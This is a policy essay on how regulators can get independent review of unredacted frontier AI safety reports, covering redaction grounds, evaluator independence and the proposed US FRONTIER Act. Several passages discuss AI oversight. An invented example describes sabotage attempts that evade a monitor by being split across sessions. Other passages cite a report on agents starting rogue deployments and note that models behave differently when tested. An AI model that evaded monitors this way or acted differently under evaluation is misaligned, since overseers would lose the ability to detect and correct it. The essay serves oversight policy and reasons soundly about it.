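# Independent review of unredacted frontier AI safety reports, and how to stop developers choosing lenient evaluators

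## Frontier safety reports and who sees which version

The developers of the most capable AI models write frontier AI safety reports, which describe the models' dangers and the safeguards against them. A developer usually keeps the full, unredacted report and publishes a copy with some passages removed. A regulator that doubts whether the full report supports the published conclusions can ask an independent party to read it and test the model. At present, the developer mostly chooses that party and often pays it.

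A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Lawmakers need a measurable threshold, so they use computing power, revenue or spending. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are classed as "large" and have heavier duties.

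The dangers in question are extreme. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Companies do not always use the term this way. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than adopting a statutory definition.

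### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing document on which dangers it tests for, what levels trigger action and what it then does. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in settings where people rely on them heavily, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research. For each threshold, the policy gives the company's own plan and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI calls its equivalent the Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI models can do, wrote a generic version for a hypothetical developer, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It has headings for monitoring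 after release, for outside assessors and for who in the company is responsible for each risk.

Developers change their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, so anyone checking whether the company followed it first has to establish which version applied at the time.

A safety report applies the framework to a specific case. Developers usually call a report on a single model a system card or model card, and publish it when they release the model. California requires large developers to include in it a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Some reports on a single model are narrower, such as Anthropic's separate Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the risk of sabotage by the model itself.

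A periodic risk report covers a company's models together as of a given date. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each must cover all the models it offers to the public, and any it uses only internally that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also state how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. It published the first report in February 2026 and the second in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post for people who work in computer security, gives the second report's length as 186 pages.

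The last kind of document comes from outside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The nearest existing examples are smaller. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the Sabotage Risk Report after reading it unredacted. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research.

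### Who reads what

Anthropic's policy is unusually explicit about who gets which text of a Risk Report.

| Reader | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| The public | A redacted text that discloses each redaction, usually with a brief reason |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted text |
| At least 200 employees | The full text |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that also approves the choice of outside reviewers | The report and the internal feedback on it |
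| Outside reviewers, when there are any | The full text, less only what the law forbids the company to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights |

Until July 2026, every Anthropic employee with regular clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic restricted access because, it said, some information is both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share across a growing company.

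Anthropic commits to an outside review only if a report covers models that have crossed its automated-research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the trust decide whether a report meets that description. The trust can also request a review on its own initiative. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

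An outside reviewer may see more than the passages missing from the public report. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five such passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence the public cannot see.

The table omits regulators because what they receive depends on the law and the country. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign the code to give their unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, but not the unredacted text of what developers publish under the act, which the developers must keep for five years. Several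 hundred employees of one company may therefore know more about a model's dangers than the state that regulates it.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. Developers differ in how much control they keep over the public version. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Anthropic requires confidentiality from its reviewers but otherwise leaves them free to publish, including about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

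### The grounds for redaction

Anthropic says it may remove text from a Risk Report for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and that there may be other reasons. The Californian act has a similar list, but it omits privacy and separately names the developer's cybersecurity and US national security. The internal version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) included "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement" that the public version left out, and this category is on neither list.

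Redactions for privacy are the easiest to justify, since the name of an employee or contractor seldom changes a risk estimate. Redacting dangerous technical detail is nearly as easy to defend. Readers don't need the steps for making a toxin, or the wording of a prompt that defeats a filter, as long as the report still includes how often the model supplied those steps or how often the prompt worked. Redacting those rates as well would remove the finding.

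Trade secrets are harder to sort because some of them bear on danger. The size of a model or the name of a customer may not, but training methods often matter, because a good score on a safety test means little if the test questions were in the training data. The Next Web found in the August 2026 report that some evaluations had leaked into Anthropic's training data after a mechanism for keeping such material out failed repeatedly. Anthropic published that fact, but another company could remove the same fact from its report by calling it a detail of its training process.

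The conflict is worst over the security of the model and the systems around it. A description of what a monitoring system fails to detect is useful to an attacker, but it is also what a reader most needs to judge whether the monitoring works.

National security and other legal restrictions can limit disclosure more than other grounds for redaction, because they may keep information from the outside reviewer as well as the public. Anthropic's legal compliance category also includes contractual obligations to third parties, which a company can partly control because it negotiates its own contracts.

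Redactions can also remove an entire incident rather than only its details. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. In a 24-minute review, Mythos 5 singled out an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full, ranked it among the most informative about the model's alignment (whether its aims match what its makers intend), and concluded that the company could have published a more general account. A quick check by a developer's own model is weak evidence, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair and still published the report without the incident.

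Marking a redaction gives readers limited information. For example, the entry "[Appendix redacted]" on the contents page of the February report shows only that an appendix exists. A better check is to ask people who have read both versions whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic (2025) did this in a pilot risk report, showing all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team and asking both to comment.

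### One finding in three versions

The finding, company and numbers in this example are all invented. A developer uses AI agents to write its own software, and an automated monitor watches them for sabotage. Staff test the monitor by planting 400 sabotage attempts.

| Version (invented) | Text (invented) |
|---|---|
| Public | "Our monitor caught 93% of planted sabotage attempts. [Redacted: security.] We judge the risk from sabotage to be low." |
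| Regulator | "Our monitor caught 93% of planted attempts. It performed less well against one class of attempt, and we are working on a fix. [Redacted: method and affected systems.] We judge the risk to be low." |
| Full | "Our monitor caught 372 of 400 planted attempts (93%). Of the 30 attempts that an agent split across two sessions, it caught 11 (37%), because it reads each session separately. The fix needs ten weeks. Until then the agents keep their present access to the build servers. We judge the risk to be low." |

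Nothing in the public version is false. The regulator's version contains a warning but omits the 37% and the ten weeks, and without those figures nobody can judge whether "low" is fair. The developer needed to hide only the method. It could have told the public that detection was much weaker against one kind of attempt and that the weakness had not been fixed, and an attacker would have learned little from that.

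### Compliance and adequacy

A reviewer with the full text can conduct two kinds of review. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its safety framework says. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards keep the danger acceptably low, even if the developer follows them exactly. Samwald and colleagues make the same division in the European code, which splits a company's periodic assessment of its own framework into "adequacy" and "adherence".

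In the invented case, the developer could pass a compliance audit under a framework that required it to test its monitor and report the overall detection rate, but an adequacy assessor would ask why the agents still had access to the build servers.

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make such weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, the company acknowledges that its models may give such people significant help but finds that they do not meet the new threshold, as The Next Web noted. Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat of concern better, which may be right. A compliance auditor would not assess that claim, because the auditor judges the company against the threshold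 in force.

Anthropic arranges the two kinds of check separately. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review its "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The external review of a Risk Report is closer to an adequacy assessment, because the reviewer comments on the strength of the reasoning, any disagreements with the key claims, and ways to reduce the risk further.

### Reading a report and testing a model

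Either kind of check can rest on documents alone or on experiments as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, distinguishes confirmation from robustness assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In confirmation, outsiders examine the developer's work by rerunning some of its tests, asking whether the tests measure what they should, or checking whether the results support the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, they apply their own methods to the model, including attempts to break its safeguards.

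OpenAI has used both outside review and outside testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It then gave outside assessors several weeks to review its methods and results, and changed the procedure after their comments. It asked them to review the experiment rather than repeat it because few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to run such an experiment. For GPT-5, outside groups ran their own tests on early versions of the model, including some with safeguards removed, and several groups could read the model's written reasoning.

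Reading a safety report costs less than testing the systems it describes, but even the unredacted version contains only what the developer knows. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but its February 2026 report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, so even a reviewer of the unredacted version would have found no account of the gap. A tester might have found it in an afternoon by sending a forbidden question through a contractor's account.

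### The kinds of evaluator

An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer, with no financial interest in it, that reviews its reports or tests its models. Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, do some of this work, as do commercial firms such as Irregular, which specializes in cybersecurity. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with continuing access. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. Governments also have their own institutes, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, both of which work with OpenAI.

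How much such an institute can do depends on its in-house capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, secure facilities and legal access a government needs to evaluate models and reports itself. A regulator with some in-house capacity can also order or perform a backcheck, a second examination of work an evaluator has already done. Backchecks are one defence against evaluator shopping, in which a developer uses its power to choose, pay, replace or admit evaluators to get a more favourable finding.

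## Why a regulator would want an outside reader

A regulator would want an outside reader for four reasons. Public reports leave out evidence that readers need to judge the conclusions. The developers who write them benefit from reassuring conclusions. A regulator may have the full text but lack people who can test its claims. An evaluator who works with several developers can compare them, which no developer can do alone.

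### What public reports omit

The most detailed evidence on omissions dates from spring 2025 and concerns models that newer ones have since surpassed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, the scores, the comparison with human experts, and the developer's interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

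At least one report gave some or all of the information for 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one gave all of it for eight of those 16. No report gave any for the other seven. Individual reports did worse than this pooled result. The best-described test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's ability, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

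*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the paper that introduced the standard, considers a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. All three reports fail this test, though it is demanding and the paper gives credit for partial information. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to compare.

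A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology between o1 and its successor, o3, though there was some. OpenAI gave both models a test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran them on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used but not that the easier one might hide an improvement. It could not have cited SecureBio's recommended method, which had not yet been published.

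Many of these gaps have nothing to do with secrecy. A developer could fill some by copying the number of questions or the human scores from the paper that introduced the test. Others may remain in the unredacted version because the developer never decided what result would change its mind. An outside reader therefore needs to be able to ask questions as well as read the full text.

Nobody appears to have repeated the STREAM comparison on reports from 2026, and the later measurements are broader and less exact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose about their models and business, found an average of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The scores partly reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety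 Index* (2026) gave nine companies grades from seven experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grade for risk assessment, a C+, and four companies failed. Those grades measure how well companies assess risk, so they are only indirect evidence about omissions.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, though it is a position paper and not a count. They argue that the more consequential a safety claim is, the less evidence outsiders get to check it. When a developer claims that outside testers found its model's help with weapons stayed below a danger threshold, it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Their main example is the disclosure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which they consider the most cooperative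 anyone can currently observe. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations, but important sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

### The author's interest

Under most safety frameworks, a finding of low risk lets a developer release its model, while a finding of high risk means delay or expensive safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Because of these incentives, a regulator shouldn't treat a developer's reading of ambiguous evidence as neutral, even though the incentives don't prove that any developer has shaded its results.

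METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows why an outside reading can matter. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, citing an internal survey on how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

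METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator should care about this even though the conclusion was right, because the same kind of weak survey could support the same conclusion about a later model that can automate research.

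Some outside reviews are largely favorable, which also helps a regulator because it can then spend its time elsewhere. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator judged the evidence "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help.

### Holding the full text without being able to test it

A regulator with the full text can spot a missing number or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but it can't tell whether a monitor catches 93% of sabotage attempts unless someone attacks the monitor. Few people outside the developers know how to do that. In the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) says that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

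Some risks also depend on equipment and habits inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The need for outside expertise is the reason most likely to weaken over time, since a government can hire people with the same skills.

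### Comparing developers

The STREAM comparison is a small example of what a reader can learn from several reports together. All three developers used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Someone who had read all three reports could ask each developer for the figure it left out, knowing that a competitor had already published the same kind of figure.

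METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. No single developer had the information to reach that conclusion about the industry.

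METR did not rank the companies, however, and tried not to invite striking comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without public notice. METR also said its need for good relationships affected how hard it objected to redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central. The pilot shows that one evaluator can gain inside access to four competitors, but relying on voluntary access limited what METR was willing to say about them. A regulator that receives unredacted reports from every developer could make some of these comparisons itself.

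### The case against

Developers' most immediate objection is that more readers mean more leaks. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI fear evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The strongest form of this objection is that an evaluator, unlike an employee, may work for a competitor next without changing jobs. The number of extra readers is a weaker argument at a company where at least 200 employees can read the full report. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they take away, and requiring a waiting period before they move to a rival. They also point out that reading material on site can be safer than sending it out. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have also discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make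 it harder to compare developers.

A second worry is that immature tests will give false assurance. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the finding that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently. An outside evaluator who runs an unreliable test may only make it look credible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard summaries of AI tests, similarly warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof that a test was rigorous.

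Restricted access makes this worse, and a headline about independent assessment won't mention the restrictions. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, announced terms that let OpenAI withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and choose which staff the assessors speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

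Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use a scale of four assurance levels to state how much confidence their work supports. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The scale helps a regulator who reads the whole audit, but it may do little for a public that sees only the words "independently reviewed". Immature tests are also less of a problem when a reviewer is checking the reasoning in a report. For example, METR could see that a survey was too small without running a new test of the model.

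Review also takes time from people who are in short supply. Charnock and colleagues accept that it may slow or displace other work, and suggest using standard contracts and having a company employee coordinate each visit. Making reviews fast enough is harder. METR's review of the February Risk Report appeared in May, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. A regulator that wants a review to influence a release has to start it before the release, though a later review can still correct the methods used for the next model.

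Advocates of outside review sometimes underrate fuller publication as an alternative. It costs little, lets any expert look for mistakes, and doesn't require the public to trust a chosen reviewer. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing at least one sample question from each test, with the name of a dangerous pathogen removed if necessary. A regulator should first ask developers to publish this kind of information, because paying a reviewer to read what they could safely publish is a waste.

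Publishing some details of a developer's testing might help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers show those details to an independent third party, who can then publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. And even readers of the fullest report can't run tests on an unreleased model or inspect the company's internal systems.

The last objection is that governments should do the reviews themselves, since they don't depend on developers for income and can handle classified information. Brundage and colleagues prefer a system with private auditors, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments having enough expertise and agility. A government can also be as secretive as a company. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the Trump administration told a few technology firms it would not publish its framework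 for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Other companies might then stay out because they knew too little about the framework. A government could avoid this problem by publishing its rules. The more lasting reason to use outsiders is that a government can order a review and hire scarce expertise for it before it has built its own team.

### When an outside review adds something

A regulator can decide this for each conclusion in a report. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something similar for papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim, the evidence needed to judge it, and who can see that evidence. If even confidential reviewers can't see the evidence, authors could keep the claim as context but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

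The regulator can start by checking whether the conclusion still follows without the redacted evidence. If it doesn't, the regulator can then consider how much harm an error could cause and whether its own documents and staff are already enough to check the evidence. The cases below are invented.

| Developer's conclusion | Without the redacted evidence | Harm if wrong | What the regulator can check | Outside review |
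|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff completed their safety training; names redacted | Still follows | Limited | Training records | Not worth it |
| The model gives little help with new biological weapons; methods and scores redacted | No support left | Mass deaths | Has the full text but can't run the tests | Yes, with access to the model |
| The model is below the cyberattack threshold; scores redacted | No support left | Very costly | A government institute has tested the same version | Only if the results disagree |
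| The sabotage monitor is adequate; a 37% detection rate redacted | Much weaker | Severe | Has the full text and can see the weakness | Demand a fix now, then have an outsider test it |

This procedure misses risks that the developer never wrote about, such as Anthropic's biological filters being off on contractor platforms. A regulator therefore has reason to order some testing when the possible harm is extreme, even if the written argument looks complete.

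A rough calculation can help a regulator judge whether a review is worth its cost. Suppose a review has a one-in-ten chance of exposing and correcting an error that would otherwise add half a percentage point to the probability of a $1 billion accident. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.005 × $1 billion, or $500,000, not counting any deaths. These probabilities are guesses, so a regulator should try several values. The saving is zero if nobody has the power or will to act on the reviewer's findings.

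## What US laws and bills require

American regulators mostly lack the power to order an independent review of unredacted safety reports or to act on its findings. Illinois law requires annual audits, but they don't begin until 2028. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on December 2 that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

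The most detailed federal plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules, receive reports and license IVOs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues, and it was still a bill in December. Its clauses show how a law can give an evaluator the full text while giving some officials less of it.

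### Which developers the bill covers

The act would set duties by the size of the training run and of the company. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) incorrectly reported that they would depend on what an AI system can do. As in California, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on money.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
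|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model; reports of serious safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework; an annual compliance audit; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

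A company needs an IVO only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, counting its affiliates. A developer that had spent $30 billion but earned $4 billion would need an audit but no IVO, however dangerous its models were. California's $500 million threshold is based only on revenue, so it would exclude a start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million, which the federal bill would class as large.

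The Under Secretary must review these thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. Raising them makes sense if harmless models come to need more than 10^26 operations. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds without a new law.

### The annual compliance audit

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that it has done so. The first audit is due a year after the act becomes law or 90 days after the company becomes a large developer, whichever is later.

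The developer chooses the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The auditor does not need a license but must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

Those rules forbid a bonus for a favorable report, but they don't address an auditor's hope of being rehired the next year. The bill doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve one developer, and a developer that drops an auditor after a critical report doesn't have to explain why.

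The developer must give the auditor access to the materials, records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the bill. The developer may impose security protocols, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. The bill doesn't require these restrictions to be reasonable or proportionate. An auditor who may not take notes would struggle to compare a long report with the test data behind it, so a regulation on these restrictions would matter a great deal.

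The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it. These requirements all concern compliance with the framework, so the hypothetical developer whose monitor caught 93% of sabotage attempts overall but only 37% of one kind could still pass.

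### Redacted and unredacted copies

Developers may redact what they publish under section 4 of the bill to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted text for at least five years. Under section 4(f)(2)(C), they must also send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A federal official would therefore receive the full text of a redacted framework without having to ask for it, which is more than California's officials get.

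Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have signed up to receive such reports. Under section 4(c)(5), the two federal officials may request access to the report, but only "redacted consistent with subsection (f)".

These clauses are hard to reconcile. Section 4(f)(2)(C) appears to entitle the Under Secretary to the unredacted audit report, because the developer publishes the report under section 4, but section 4(c)(5) gives the Under Secretary only the redacted version. A court might decide that the specific rule about audit reports overrides the general rule about publications, in which case no official would see the whole report. Or it might apply both provisions. The Under Secretary, who writes the rules, would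 then receive the full report, while the Attorney General, who sues for penalties but isn't mentioned in section 4(f)(2)(C), would see only the redacted copy.

The Under Secretary may issue regulations on redaction procedures and could try to settle the point in them. Congress could settle it more safely by amending section 4(c)(5) to give both officials the unredacted report on request.

The permission to redact "risk-prevention mechanisms" is also broad. A developer could fairly use it to hide how a sabotage monitor works, and might claim that it also covers the 37% detection rate. A separate clause bars developers from knowingly giving a false impression in their reports on new models, including about the results of risk assessments. Publishing the 93% figure while redacting the 37% might break that rule. The developer could respond that the bill allowed the redaction, and could invoke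 the defense that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

Another gap is that section 4(f) covers publications "pursuant to this section", which may exclude a periodic risk report that a company publishes by choice. Officials could then receive the full text of the short report the bill requires, but not of the 186-page report in which the company makes its argument. An auditor or IVO would still have a good claim to the longer report, since each may see whatever information its work reasonably requires.

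### The adequacy assessment

A very large developer must also retain an IVO to continually assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The duty extends to models the company uses only internally. It begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client, or 90 days after the developer becomes very large, whichever is later.

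The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In its simplest form, safeguards are adequate if B > p × L, where B is the anticipated benefits, p is the probability of catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. A hypothetical model with anticipated benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe would pass, because its expected loss is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion.

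Few people would call a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale acceptably low. The formula also requires the IVO to estimate a product's benefits, which takes different skills from finding flaws in a monitor. A developer could then improve its result by forecasting larger benefits without reducing the danger. The Under Secretary could limit the problem by setting minimum requirements for assessments, but the definition itself is in the statute.

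IVOs get stronger access rights than auditors in one respect. The developer must give them access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems on request, and its security protocols must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer materially limits the scope or the access, the IVO must describe the limit in its report. The bill doesn't specify whether "systems" includes versions of a model without safeguards, or the computing power to test them.

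The IVO decides how often to report based on how serious the risks are and how fast they change, but it must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't bargain over a finished report before the government sees it. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft, which the developer could use to correct errors or ask for gentler wording.

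If a report arrives on March 1, the developer has until March 15 to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has a week, until March 22 at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By March 31, the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. If the IVO later concludes that new information undermines an assessment, it has seven days to submit a supplemental report.

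The redaction rules for assessments are tighter than those for audits. Developers may redact only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect an interest on the list, which here includes privacy. An official who thinks a redaction is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide whether the redaction follows the rules and may read the unredacted report privately. Journalists and researchers can't request a review, and the bill provides no equivalent process for audit reports or frameworks.

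Section 5(n) also gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials on request, a right they don't have for the audit under section 4(c)(5). But section 5 allows fines only for violations of the subsections it lists, and subsection (n) isn't one of them. The Attorney General can seek an injunction to enforce any part of the section, so a developer that refused to hand over the full assessment could face a court order but not the usual fine of up to $1 million a day. The omission looks like a drafting error, because the list does include subsection (k), which covers how state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duties on developers.

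### Acting on a bad finding

An IVO can recommend corrections, and the developer has to respond to them, but no clause requires the developer to carry them out. A developer could respond that it plans to do nothing, receive an opinion that its safeguards are inadequate, send that opinion to the government on time and still meet its reporting duties.

If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill requires it to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day.

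There are few remedies between a polite reply and a shutdown. An IVO might find the weakness in the hypothetical sabotage monitor serious but be unable to say that catastrophe is imminent. The agents would then keep their access to the build servers for the ten weeks the fix takes, though publicity might persuade the developer to act sooner. In November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

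### Checking the IVOs

The government would license IVOs, and each developer would pick its own from those with a license. The bill doesn't specify who pays, but presumably the developer does, since it retains the IVO. The bill expressly bans payments tied to results only in its section on compliance audits. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest largely to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

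An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before granting a license. Panels of experts on particular dangers can advise on the decision.

The Under Secretary can also order an ad hoc assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, check whether the developer has made the recommended corrections, or examine a significant change in risk after an incident. The Under Secretary can require either the developer to "obtain" the assessment or a licensed IVO to prepare it. If the developer obtains it, the bill doesn't prevent the company from using the same IVO again. A regulator who suspects that an IVO has been lenient would need to direct a different one to do the work, and the bill doesn't specify who would pay that IVO.

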